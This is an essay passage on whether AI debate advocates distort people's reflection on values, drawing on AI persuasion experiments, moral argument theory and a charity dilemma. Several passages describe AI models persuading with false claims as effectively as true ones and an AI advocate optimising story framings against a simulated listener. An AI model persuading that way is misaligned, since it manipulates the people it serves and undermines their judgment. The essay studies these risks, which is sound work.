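*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Nineteen professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved them by 5.9 points more.

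The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the message length and writing speed of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so other differences could have affected the comparison.

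This suggests that the filter may have a built-in advantage. Its advocate can cite dozens of findings about the contaminant, the water supply and the cost per life, while Hanna's advocate may run out of facts after describing her illness and her chances in surgery. But this advantage has little to do with which side is right. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and listeners were almost no more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

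Facts can be vivid too, which limits what these results say about abstract positions. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. The model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants, including those who gave nothing, on average rated the model as more emotionally moving and more informative than the canvassers. No version of the model told stories instead, so the test can't show that facts raise more money than stories do.

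These experiments also differ from a debate because nobody argued the other side. In a debate, an opponent could point out that several of the 37 claims are false, or make 37 claims of their own.

The follow-up surveys are somewhat reassuring for a person who decides after a week. One month after talking with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion, though those conversations used a mixture of strategies, so the figure isn't specific to facts. In the 2026 experiments, where the AI models relied on facts, their effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If facts in a long conversation faded as fast as an isolated statistic, the AI models should have lost a larger share of their effect than the human persuaders, who mostly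 relied on other approaches, but there was no sign of that. Neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

### What remains of the vivid side's advantage

The best-supported advantage of vivid messages is in memory. A story's influence on beliefs outlasts a statistic's by at least a day and probably by a week, though nobody has shown the latter directly. Right after a debate, a vivid presentation may have a small effect on attitudes, but a large number of relevant facts looks at least as useful. The evidence that naming a victim increases charitable donations has become weak, even though named victims reliably stir more emotion.

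Nearly all of this evidence compares two ways of presenting a cause, while Hanna's advantage comes from the cause itself. The filter's advocate can make up some of the difference by telling the story of one resident who died from the contaminant. But the filter can no longer save that resident, and nobody can name the five people it would save. These experiments didn't test whether this difference matters when both advocates present their cases as vividly as they can.

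## What records of public opinion and debate tournaments show

Records of public opinion can help show whether some moral positions are easier to argue for than others. A position with such an advantage should gain supporters over decades of ordinary conversation, no matter who argues for it. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and other researchers in Sweden have developed this idea into moral argument theory and tested it against opinion surveys.

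### Arguments that count with nearly everyone

The theory builds on a finding that American liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give about equal weight to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers both decency and what people hold sacred. Later versions of the theory add liberty to the concerns both groups share. An argument that a law is cruel can therefore persuade nearly anyone, while an argument that it breaks with tradition persuades mainly conservatives. According to *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, almost nobody values arguments from loyalty, authority or purity more highly than arguments from harm, fairness or liberty.

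*Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) uses a mathematical model to show how this difference could shift opinion across a whole population. Suppose harm, fairness and liberty support one position better than its rival, giving it an argument advantage. Liberals who hear both sides will switch toward that position more often than away from it. Conservatives switch equally readily in either direction, but as more liberals adopt the position, conservatives hear the case for it more often and start to move the same way. Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* (Institute for Futures Studies).

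### How opinion drifts

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for how opinions change. In the model, everyone holds one of two opinions and sometimes hears an argument from a randomly chosen person. If that person disagrees with them, a conservative switches with probability *s* in either direction. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability *s*, but away from it with probability only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1.

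Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* its share of the whole population. If everyone hears one argument per round, the shares change each round by

- *s*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)] among liberals, and
- *s*(*p* − *c*) among conservatives.

In an example with *s* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives start out holding the advantaged opinion. In the first round, 250 of the 500 liberals who reject the opinion hear from someone who holds it, and 50 of them switch. Another 250 liberals who hold it hear from someone who rejects it, but only 25 switch, so the opinion gains 25 liberals. Among conservatives, 50 people switch each way, so the total stays the same. In the second round, 1,025 of the 2,000 people hold the opinion, so conservatives hear arguments for it slightly more often than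 arguments against it, and two or three more conservatives come to hold it.

| Round | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| 10 | 69% | 57% | 12 |
| 20 | 80% | 69% | 11 |
| 40 | 93% | 87% | 6 |

The arguments stay the same throughout, and nobody learns new facts. A smaller advantage makes the drift much slower. With *a* = 0.1, 55% of the whole population would hold the opinion after 20 rounds, compared with 75% in the example.

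The gap between the groups widens before it narrows, so a survey taken in round 10 would look like evidence of polarization even though both groups were moving in the same direction. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) reports that American liberals and conservatives have both moved in the liberal direction on a wide range of moral issues. Baldassarri and Park, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about polarization* (2019), similarly found that Democrats adopted progressive moral views early and Republicans adopted them more slowly.

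### Measuring the advantage

To test the theory, researchers need to measure the advantage without looking at which side is winning. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, asked 568 Americans about 98 moral questions, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. After answering yes or no, participants saw a list of general arguments, for example that someone acts unfairly or shows a lack of respect for authority. They ticked those that supported their own answer, then those they expected someone with the opposite answer to choose.

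Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, calculate the advantage from four kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant thinks that fairness and harm support "yes" and that liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is

2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25.

The average over all participants is the position's score, which can range from −1 to 1.

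This measure would be unreliable if people ticked more arguments for whichever side they were on, but Vartanova and colleagues found little sign of that in the United States. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the agreement between liberals and conservatives was 0.93, and two random halves of the same sample would have agreed at about 0.94. Agreement was weaker in Brazil, where it was 0.53 between people on opposite sides of an issue and would have been 0.72 with sampling error alone.

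A more basic limitation is that the score records whether a kind of argument applies but not how good the argument is, so a flimsy appeal to fairness counts as much as a decisive one. Participants also worked from a list the researchers supplied, and may have ticked arguments that would never have come up in a real conversation.

### Forty-four years of American opinion

In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues compared argument advantages with 44 years of polling on 74 moral issues. Jansson and Strimling (2025) summarise the result in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, writing that the advantage explained more than half the variation in how fast opinion changed. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity explained little.

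That test covered trends that had already happened. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) registered forecasts before the next release of the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans. The forecasts got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for extending past trends and about 50% for guessing.

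The forecasts were much less accurate about the size of the changes. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for assuming that nothing would change, and extending past trends did just as well. Some of the error came from the survey itself, because the pandemic forced it online and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Events also contributed. One of the worst misses was on a question about free speech for people who want the military to run the country, which Americans answered in the months around the attack on the Capitol. When the team left out 14 questions related to such events, a choice they made after seeing the results, the forecasts got 76% of directions right and beat the extended trends on size as well.

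If conversation drives these trends, liberals who talk about politics more should be more likely to hold the advantaged opinion. The model predicts no such effect for conservatives, since an average conversation doesn't push them either way. Eriksson and colleagues checked these predictions in two national surveys, of 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. Among liberals, a one-standard-deviation increase in how often people discussed politics went with 13% higher odds of holding the advantaged opinion, roughly the difference between 60% and 63% support. The association was stronger on issues where the advantage was larger. Among conservatives, one survey showed no association and the other a slight one in the opposite direction.

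This fits the theory well, but the respondents reported their habits at a single point in time. Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for education, age, gender, ethnicity and media use, but acknowledge that some other factor could be responsible. For instance, people who enjoy politics may both talk about it more and work harder to make their opinions consistent. *The Value Clarification Hypothesis* reports the same lopsided pattern for education, which is associated with more liberal moral views among liberals but has almost no association with the views of strong conservatives. It proposes that education helps people match their positions to the values they already have. Discussion might do the same, even when neither person persuades the other.

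### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

The United States is only one case, and its liberal and conservative camps are unusual. In their 2025 test, Strimling and colleagues used international surveys covering 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They registered the main analysis in advance and had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments.

Across all 33 issues, the correlation between a position's advantage and its rate of change was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83), so the advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation. The registered analysis used two smaller sets of issues. The correlation was 0.87 in the set of ten issues and 0.54 in the set of 15 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83). Opinion also moved faster toward the advantaged side in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness, as the model predicts, though the evidence was weaker (*p* =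 0.029).

The theory's prediction was furthest off on immigration. Participants thought the shared arguments clearly favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, with an advantage of 0.47, but support for equal rights fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about its economic and social consequences, which the theory leaves out. Acceptance of parents beating their children also moved against the prediction, rising in the 35 countries with data even though the shared arguments counted against physical punishment.

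A more general problem is that positions supported by loyalty, authority and purity lost ground about as reliably as positions supported by harm, fairness and liberty gained it. The correlation for loyalty, authority and purity arguments was −0.65. Strimling and colleagues see this as support for their theory, which predicts it. But the same numbers would appear if people had come to care less about tradition and religion for reasons unrelated to argument. About half of the 33 questions concern sex, marriage, gender roles or abortion, so a single change in attitudes to family life could account for many of the theory's successes.

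### Why gay rights moved faster than abortion or euthanasia

Same-sex marriage is the theory's clearest example. Supporters can appeal to equal treatment and the freedom to marry whom one wants, while opponents usually appeal to religion and tradition. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling contrasts this with euthanasia and banning pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments and opinion changes more slowly.

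Abortion resembles euthanasia in this respect. One side can appeal to a woman's freedom and the other to harm to the fetus. With euthanasia, a patient's freedom to choose stands against the danger that frail people will feel pressure to die. The figures from the 2025 international test show the difference:

| Position | Argument advantage | Support after ten years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
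| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 66% |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 57% |
| Euthanasia can be justified | 0.19 | 57% |

The last column converts the measured rates of change into percentages for a society moving at the global average rate. Particular countries and questions can differ a lot. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues note in *Trends in public opinion* that opinion on abortion rights in the United States has barely moved. Internationally, the view that abortion is wrong when a family is too poor to support another child has hardly changed either.

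The choice between Hanna's operation and the water filter would probably show little argument advantage in this sense, because both advocates appeal to preventing harm. Any advantage for Hanna would have to come from something else, such as the vividness of her case. The theory may also not apply to this choice. A policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies warns that the model is meant for moral issues and is unsuited to predicting opinion on economics or technology.

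### Do the arguments change minds?

The surveys show which positions gained support, but nobody in them was assigned to hear an argument, so Jansson and Strimling ran an experiment. They asked Americans how far they agreed with nine positions, such as support for universal healthcare and opposition to pornography, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later, the participants rated the positions again. Before doing so, a third read a short argument for each position based on harm or fairness, a third read one based on loyalty, authority or purity, and the rest read nothing. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 375 participants remained.

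The average changes in agreement were:

| | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Harm or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

The results are very close to what the model assumes. Reading arguments from harm or fairness moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points, or half a standard deviation, compared with reading nothing. Arguments from loyalty, authority or purity moved conservatives by 8 points and had no significant effect on liberals.

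Nine points is small on a 200-point scale, though a few sentences could hardly do more, and the model requires only occasional switches. A bigger worry is that people rated the positions immediately after reading, with nobody arguing the other side, so the experiment can't show whether the change would last. Some arguments also didn't work as intended. For three of the nine positions, arguments from loyalty, authority or purity seemed to move liberals and conservatives in the same direction, though the results for single positions are too noisy to interpret.

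Earlier experiments on moral arguments gave mixed results. In one that Jansson and Strimling describe, liberals responded to appeals to loyalty, authority or purity when these supported a liberal position. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, moral reframing persuaded people less than the basic instruction did. Matching an argument to someone's values may therefore matter less in a long conversation full of facts than in an argument of two or three sentences.

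### What the opinion record leaves open

Even if arguments sometimes change minds, they may not have caused most of the long-term trend. Rising prosperity is one competing explanation. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies become richer and more secure, people care less about survival and more about self-expression and individual rights. This shift would move many of the same opinions in the same direction. Strimling and colleagues reply that nobody has used Inglehart's theory to predict which opinions will change fastest, whereas theirs makes a prediction for each issue. That is a fair point in favour of their theory, but a theory can predict well because it uses a measure that is correlated with the real cause.

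Opinions might also shape the arguments. Researchers measured the advantages recently, after much of the change in opinion had happened. Support for gay rights may have grown partly because fairness arguments favoured it, but people may also find those arguments more obvious now that most people around them accept gay rights. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues on disputes about women's bodies, in which people often used claims about harm to defend a position they held for other reasons.

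The record also doesn't show whether the positions that won were better. In the model, an opinion spreads because its supporters' arguments work on more people. If everyone accepted arguments from authority and only half also accepted arguments from harm, opinion would move toward obedience under the same equations. Whether the actual drift counts as moral progress or as a bias depends on whether harm, fairness and liberty deserve their wider appeal, which surveys can't determine.

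### What tournament results could add

Competitive debating offers a more controlled way to look for such advantages. At many tournaments, organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion, regardless of what they believe, and hold debates on the same motion in many rooms at once. Like the swap test, random assignment evens out skill between the two sides, so an uneven win rate suggests that the motion or the format favours one of them.

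As an invented example, suppose the side proposing the motion wins 45% of debates across 20 motions. This would suggest that the format favours the opposition by about five points, perhaps because the opposition speaks last. The result could also reflect something the motions have in common, such as asking the proposing side to defend a change. To separate these explanations, organisers would have to run some of the same motions with the speaking order reversed.

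If the proposing side won 60% of the debates on one motion, that would suggest the motion is easier to argue for than the others, but a single motion is rarely debated often enough to be sure. With 100 debates, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. A false alarm is even more likely if the motion was picked for being the most lopsided of 20.

Tournament results would probably understate how uneven moral questions are in general, because organisers try to choose motions that either side can win. The results would also reflect an unusual audience, since debate judges are supposed to set aside their own opinions and reward the better arguments, while people deciding what to value have to consult their own.

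## What unequal arguments mean for reflection on values

The person with the $100,000 is listening to AI advocates in order to find out what to value. If one position is easier to argue for, that person may end up with a conviction that feels well considered but owes something to which case was easier to make. As an argument, the worry looks like this:

1. People who reflect on their values by hearing AI advocates tend to adopt the position that wins.
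2. Which position wins depends partly on how easy it is to argue for.
3. A position can be easy to argue for without being the one a person would endorse after fuller reflection.
4. So a person's endorsement after such a debate is weaker evidence of what they would endorse after fuller reflection than it seems.

Even if this conclusion holds, the person may still have chosen correctly, and hearing advocates may still be useful. The conclusion applies mainly when the side that was easier to argue for wins. A win for the other side deserves more trust than it seems to, as with the odds correction for factual debates.

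### Testing the premises on Hanna and the filter

People who lean strongly one way rarely change sides after one debate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with an AI model moved opinions by roughly ten points out of 100. A shift of that size toward Hanna wouldn't change the decision of someone who favours the filter by 80 to 20, but it could change the decision of someone who favours it by 52 to 48. People who want help with a decision are often that close to the middle. Even a temporary shift could determine where the money goes if the person transfers it the same evening.

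There is good evidence that how easy a position is to argue affects who wins, but it doesn't show which side benefits here. Hanna's story is easier to remember, while the filter's advocate has more facts to cite. Both appeal to preventing harm, so neither gains an advantage from having an argument that nearly everyone accepts.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has seen what the person would think after fuller reflection. We can make progress by separating the parts of Hanna's appeal and asking which ones the person would want to count. Few people believe a child's life is worth more because her advocate has a good photograph, so if the photograph settles the decision, the person has endorsed the operation for a reason they reject.

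The person may also prefer the operation because it will definitely save someone, but this reason is less clear, since the filter is almost certain to save someone too. It lowers each resident's risk only slightly, but it does so for five million people. If the figures are right and the deaths are independent, the chance that the filter saves nobody is *e*^(−5), or about 0.7%, and the chance that it saves at least two people is about 96%.

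If someone drops their preference for Hanna on learning this, one more fact was enough to undo their endorsement. But a person who keeps the preference may care about helping a particular child whose name they know. In that case, the vivid argument persuaded them by appealing to something they really value, so its success was not a mistake.

### What a feeling for Hanna can tell the person

Some philosophers would object to treating emotion as a source of error at all. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that people tell right from wrong through feeling, and that reason alone can't move anyone to act. Martha Nussbaum, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), argues that emotions are themselves judgments about what is important for a good life. On her view, a reader who is moved by Hanna's illness understands more about what her death would mean than one who feels nothing.

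Other philosophers and psychologists distrust such feelings because they depend so much on who is nearby. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, distance alone can't excuse us from saving one far away. Joshua Greene compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. In *Against Empathy* (2016), Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up only the people it points at.

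Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. People who had first imagined how she felt were more willing to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. Hanna's advocate would ask for much the same thing.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The person's feeling for Hanna can be entirely accurate about her and still contain no information about the five residents the filter would save. Someone who feels little for those five has had nothing to react to, and hasn't judged that they matter less. Hume noticed that we sympathize more with people close to us, and thought that we correct for this by taking a more general point of view. This suggests helping the person feel more for the residents instead of less for Hanna.

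The case against nearness also has a gap. The philosopher Selim Berker objected to Greene that facts about the brain can't show that nearness is morally irrelevant, because someone still has to make that moral judgment. Parents of a sick child would rightly object to being told that nearness doesn't matter. But the person with the $100,000 has never met Hanna, and any nearness they feel comes from her advocate's speech.

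### Does an easy argument point to the truth?

A position may also be easy to argue for because it is right. If people with very different outlooks agree that cruelty counts against a law, their agreement seems to be evidence that it does, much as it would be if independent witnesses told the same story.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet that shows when agreement among people is good evidence. Suppose 11 people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, so pooling their opinions is worse than relying on one person.

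Researchers can check which of these cases they are in when the question is factual, but when it concerns a basic moral premise, people's reliability is part of what is in dispute. People's moral judgments may also not be independent of one another. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy as guides to what is right. If a billion people share a moral reaction because it helped their ancestors raise children, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one person's opinion.

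Wei Dai points to another common cause in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). Dai suggests that human morality is often the product of status games, in which people compete to look good and so exaggerate fairly random parts of what they value. A premise could then be popular because endorsing it earns approval.

Neither explanation shows that a particular premise is false. Evolution also gave people the ability to count, and nobody doubts arithmetic for that reason. The filter's advocate can use arithmetic to check the number of deaths, but there is no comparable way to check how much each death should matter. So near-universal agreement on a moral premise is some evidence for it, but weaker than the same agreement would be for a factual claim.

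### Moral progress or bias

The same question arises about whole societies. Opinion has shifted over time toward positions that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support. This could be moral progress, with people noticing whom their customs hurt. Or it could be a bias against values such as loyalty, which lose influence because fewer listeners share them rather than because anyone has found a fault in them.

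The equations of moral argument theory suggest that opinion change may resemble reflection in some groups but not others. In the model, liberals move toward the advantaged opinion because the arguments for it appeal to concerns they already have, which looks something like reflection. Conservatives find both sides equally convincing, so by their own standards they have no reason to change, and they move only because they hear one side more often.

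AI advocates could remove that second influence by presenting both sides equally often. In the example with an argument advantage of 0.5, liberals who hold the advantaged opinion are half as likely to switch as liberals who reject it. With equal exposure, the share of liberals holding the opinion would settle at two thirds, because equal numbers would then switch in each direction. Conservatives would stay evenly split. In the original model, both groups keep moving until nearly everyone agrees.

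Equal exposure would not show that the remaining drift among liberals is progress, since a shallow appeal to fairness could still produce it.

A good way to judge a change in someone's values is to ask whether they would have accepted the process beforehand, without knowing where it would lead. Most people would agree to learn how many residents drink the water, but few would agree to hear the same frightening story every evening for a month. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed doesn't help much, because someone who has come to care less about loyalty will probably judge the change by their new values and approve of it, and so will someone whom an advocate misled.

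### If there is no final answer to miss

The argument depends on there being something the person would endorse after fuller reflection. Many philosophers who doubt that values exist independently of people rely on the same idea. They hold that a person ought to value whatever a better-informed and more thoughtful version of them would value.

It is hard to say who that improved person is. Suppose the person with the $100,000 spends a month with statisticians and then a month on a children's ward, and ends up funding the filter. If they had visited the ward first, they might have understood the statisticians differently and paid for the operation. They would have the same information in both cases and would have made no obvious mistake in either.

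More information may not settle the matter, because facts about Hanna and the water don't determine how much weight to give a rescue that is certain. Letting the person choose their own method of reflection doesn't settle it either, since they may be as unsure about methods as about charities. They could ask which method their improved self would choose, but that requires first knowing how to improve them.

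If no method has special authority, there is no answer that fuller reflection would give, so an easy argument can't lead the person away from it. The third premise then doesn't hold as stated, but two weaker versions of it do.

Different ways of reflecting may still lead to many of the same conclusions. Perhaps every reasonable version of the person would refuse to give the money to a charity that does nothing, even if they disagree about Hanna. An advocate who makes the useless charity sound appealing would then lead the person into a mistake by any standard they might adopt.

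The person also has standards now, such as not wanting the speaking order or the quality of a photograph to decide where the money goes. A debate can violate those standards whether or not an ideal answer exists. The person's endorsement may therefore depend on things they don't want to count, which is reason enough to reconsider it.

Persuasion may be even more worrying if there is no final answer to find. If reflection partly creates a person's values, an advocate with a built-in advantage helps decide who that person becomes, and can't claim to have been helping them discover it. People with firm convictions have more to lose than people who are still unsure, because a debate could replace something they care about with something no better justified.

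### Advocates that search for weak spots

An AI system can try many approaches to persuading people and keep what works, whereas human advocates have to guess what will move a listener. Dai lists intentional and unintentional manipulation of people by AI systems among neglected problems. He treats them as cases of a more general problem, that human values may become unreliable in situations unlike those in which people formed them.

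Manipulation could happen without any intent. Suppose an AI advocate tests 100 equally accurate ways of telling Hanna's story on a simulation of the person, and the simulated reactions vary with a standard deviation of five points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best version will score about 12.5 points above the average. Suppose reactions to different ways of presenting the filter's figures have a standard deviation of only two points. Testing 100 of those would raise the filter's score by only about five points. Two equally skilled advocates would then have produced a gap of 7.5 points without lying or adding any information about which cause is better.

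Protecting someone from manipulative arguments is harder than manipulating them. An advocate can measure success by whether the person agrees, but a system meant to protect the person has no such measure, because good and manipulative arguments both end in agreement. People who are certain of a simple value can refuse to listen, but people who are unsure, or who care about many things at once, are more exposed because they need to hear arguments to work out what they think.

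People have some protection because most of them notice when a moving story and a careful calculation support different conclusions, and they slow down. This protection is weaker when the advocate has found an approach that appeals to both emotion and reasoning, since people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. Debates could become less biased if a biased judge is willing to change once the bias is pointed out, because the advocates have a reason to point it out, but more biased if the judge enjoys having the bias confirmed. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they present this only as an intuition. On questions of value, one person may have both kinds of bias. They might be embarrassed to learn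 that a photograph swayed them but unwilling to hear that they care too little about strangers.

### When the advantages pull in opposite directions

Vividness helps whichever position is easiest to picture, but an argument too long to check can help a position that nobody can picture. Suppose a third advocate asks for the $100,000 on behalf of a foundation that studies how to prevent a catastrophe centuries from now. The advocate presents a 40-step argument that the money has a one in a hundred million chance of saving a trillion people. On average, that comes to 10,000 lives, compared with five for the filter.

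If the person is 95% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, they should be about 13% sure of the whole argument. But 13% of 10,000 lives is still about 1,300 lives. By this calculation, the person should choose the filter only if they think the argument has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. The other advocates may know from experience that such arguments tend to be wrong, but be unable to identify the faulty step or justify a probability that low. Because the advocate chooses how large the stakes are, they can make them large enough to outweigh a great deal of doubt.

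The two advantages can combine against a position in the middle instead of cancelling out. Suppose half the listeners choose the most moving case and the other half choose the one with the largest number. Hanna and the foundation each win half the time, so a swap test between them would find no built-in advantage. The filter never wins, because its case is less moving than Hanna's and its number is smaller than the foundation's. Yet its case may be the easiest of the three to check, since it rests on three claims that can be traced to measurements.

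In this example, listeners would make the same choice no matter which cause was best. An even win rate therefore doesn't prove that a debate is fair, because two large opposing biases can also produce one.

### What each remedy corrects and costs

The simplest way to reduce the effect of vividness is to present every position both vividly and abstractly. Hanna's advocate would have to state that the operation costs $100,000 per life saved, against $20,000 for the filter, and the filter's advocate would have to describe what the contaminant does to one family. This corrects differences in style, but the filter's advocate still can't name the five people it would save, and the choice of victim matters if one person's story stands for millions of residents. Presenting both forms also makes the debate longer, and the experiments with both a story and figures suggest that the combination may leave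 people less willing to give to anyone.

Swapping the advocates corrects for differences in their skill and leanings, but not for advantages that belong to the position itself. It also requires a second debate. A person who has heard the first debate can't judge the second independently of it, and repetition may make the arguments more persuasive, so swapping works better for testing a debate format on many people than for helping one person decide.

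Giving both sides equal length and having them close simultaneously removes the benefit of talking more or speaking last. Both rules are easy to apply, but equal length isn't always fair. The filter's advocate has to explain how a risk of one in a million adds up to five deaths, while Hanna's advocate can make her case in a paragraph. Simultaneous closings also leave two speeches unanswered instead of one, so the rules should forbid new factual claims in them.

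Delay gives strong feelings time to settle and lets the person check a few facts. But unless the person rereads both cases before deciding, it may make the imbalance worse, because people remember stories longer than statistics. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats delay and inaction as fallbacks that are usually safe, though perhaps not the best option. That makes sense for an AI system about to do something drastic, but Hanna may not survive a long wait. If the five lives the filter would save are spread evenly over a year, each week of delay loses about a tenth of a life. A rule that always favours waiting gives a built-in advantage to causes that aren't urgent.

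Rejecting any argument that depends on a single step would stop the foundation's advocate, but it would also penalize honest chains of reasoning, as the debate rules against obfuscation already do. This penalty may do more harm in ethics than in medicine, because a moral case often depends on a single principle, such as that nobody may own another person, and adding separate considerations wouldn't make it any stronger.

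Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a related test that looks at an argument's style instead of its structure. He asks how easily someone could use a way of reasoning to defend whatever they had already decided. He calls resistance to such abuse "galaxy brain resistance", and *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* quotes his reason for wanting it: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". The foundation's case does badly on this test because another advocate could multiply a tiny probability by a trillion lives to defend almost any project, including one that opposes the foundation. The case for the filter does better because it would fail if the water turned out to be clean.

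Buterin also recommends fixed principles that override clever reasoning. For example, the person might decide before the debate never to give to a cause whose results nobody could ever observe. This protects them from bad arguments they can't refute, but it blocks good arguments just as effectively. Someone whose fixed principle was that only their own countrymen matter would be just as hard to persuade. Such principles do less harm when they limit what a person will do after a single debate than when they limit what the person may come to believe.

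The last remedy is to withhold a verdict. Irving and Askell describe giving up on some questions as their most powerful option, since nobody has to make an AI system answer what people can't judge. But the person still has to do something with the $100,000, and keeping it is also a choice. A debate could instead end by identifying what the decision depends on. In this case, the advocates might agree that the operation is the better choice only for someone who gives Hanna's life more than five times the weight of each life the filter would save. The person can then consider that question without the advocates. However, the advocates still influence how the person frames it, and "five times the weight" already sounds like an accusation against anyone who would choose Hanna.

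### Why win rates can't correct a verdict about values

The odds correction doesn't work for values, because the only figure available is how often a position wins overall. Suppose vivid causes win 70% of their debates against abstract ones. Very different situations would produce that figure:

| How often the vivid cause is the better one | It wins when better | It wins when worse | What a win shows |
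|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0% | It is certainly better |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | It is somewhat more likely to be better |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | Nothing |

More debates would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't show which row is true. Borrowing the rates from factual debates wouldn't solve this either, because some of the influence that counts as error in a factual debate may be a value the person wants to keep here, and the correction would remove it along with the bias.

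A partial substitute is to check whether the verdict depends on features that shouldn't affect it, whatever the right verdict is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes an example from a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers responded differently to white-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have mattered. Irving and Askell suggest testing whether a few steps of debate would reduce the difference.

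The same method would work for Hanna and the filter. Suppose 200 people hear the debate with Hanna's advocate speaking last, and 62% choose the operation. Another 200 hear her advocate speak first, and 48% choose it. If the two groups are alike, the order would change the decision of at least 14 in every 100 people. That includes at least 14 of every 62 who chose the operation after hearing her advocate last, or nearly one in four. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap is about 4 to 24 points.

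Someone who made that choice now has a reason to doubt it, even without knowing which cause is better. Organisers could also compare formats this way and keep the one with the smallest gap. But a small gap wouldn't show that people choose well, since someone who always picks the most moving story would pass the test perfectly.

The test also needs agreement about which features are irrelevant. Nearly everyone would say speaking order is, and most would say the same of a photograph's quality. It is much harder to say whether Hanna's name is irrelevant. The filter's advocate would say the name distracts from five equally real people, while Hanna's advocate would say that the person can know exactly whom they are saving, and that this is part of the reason to save her.
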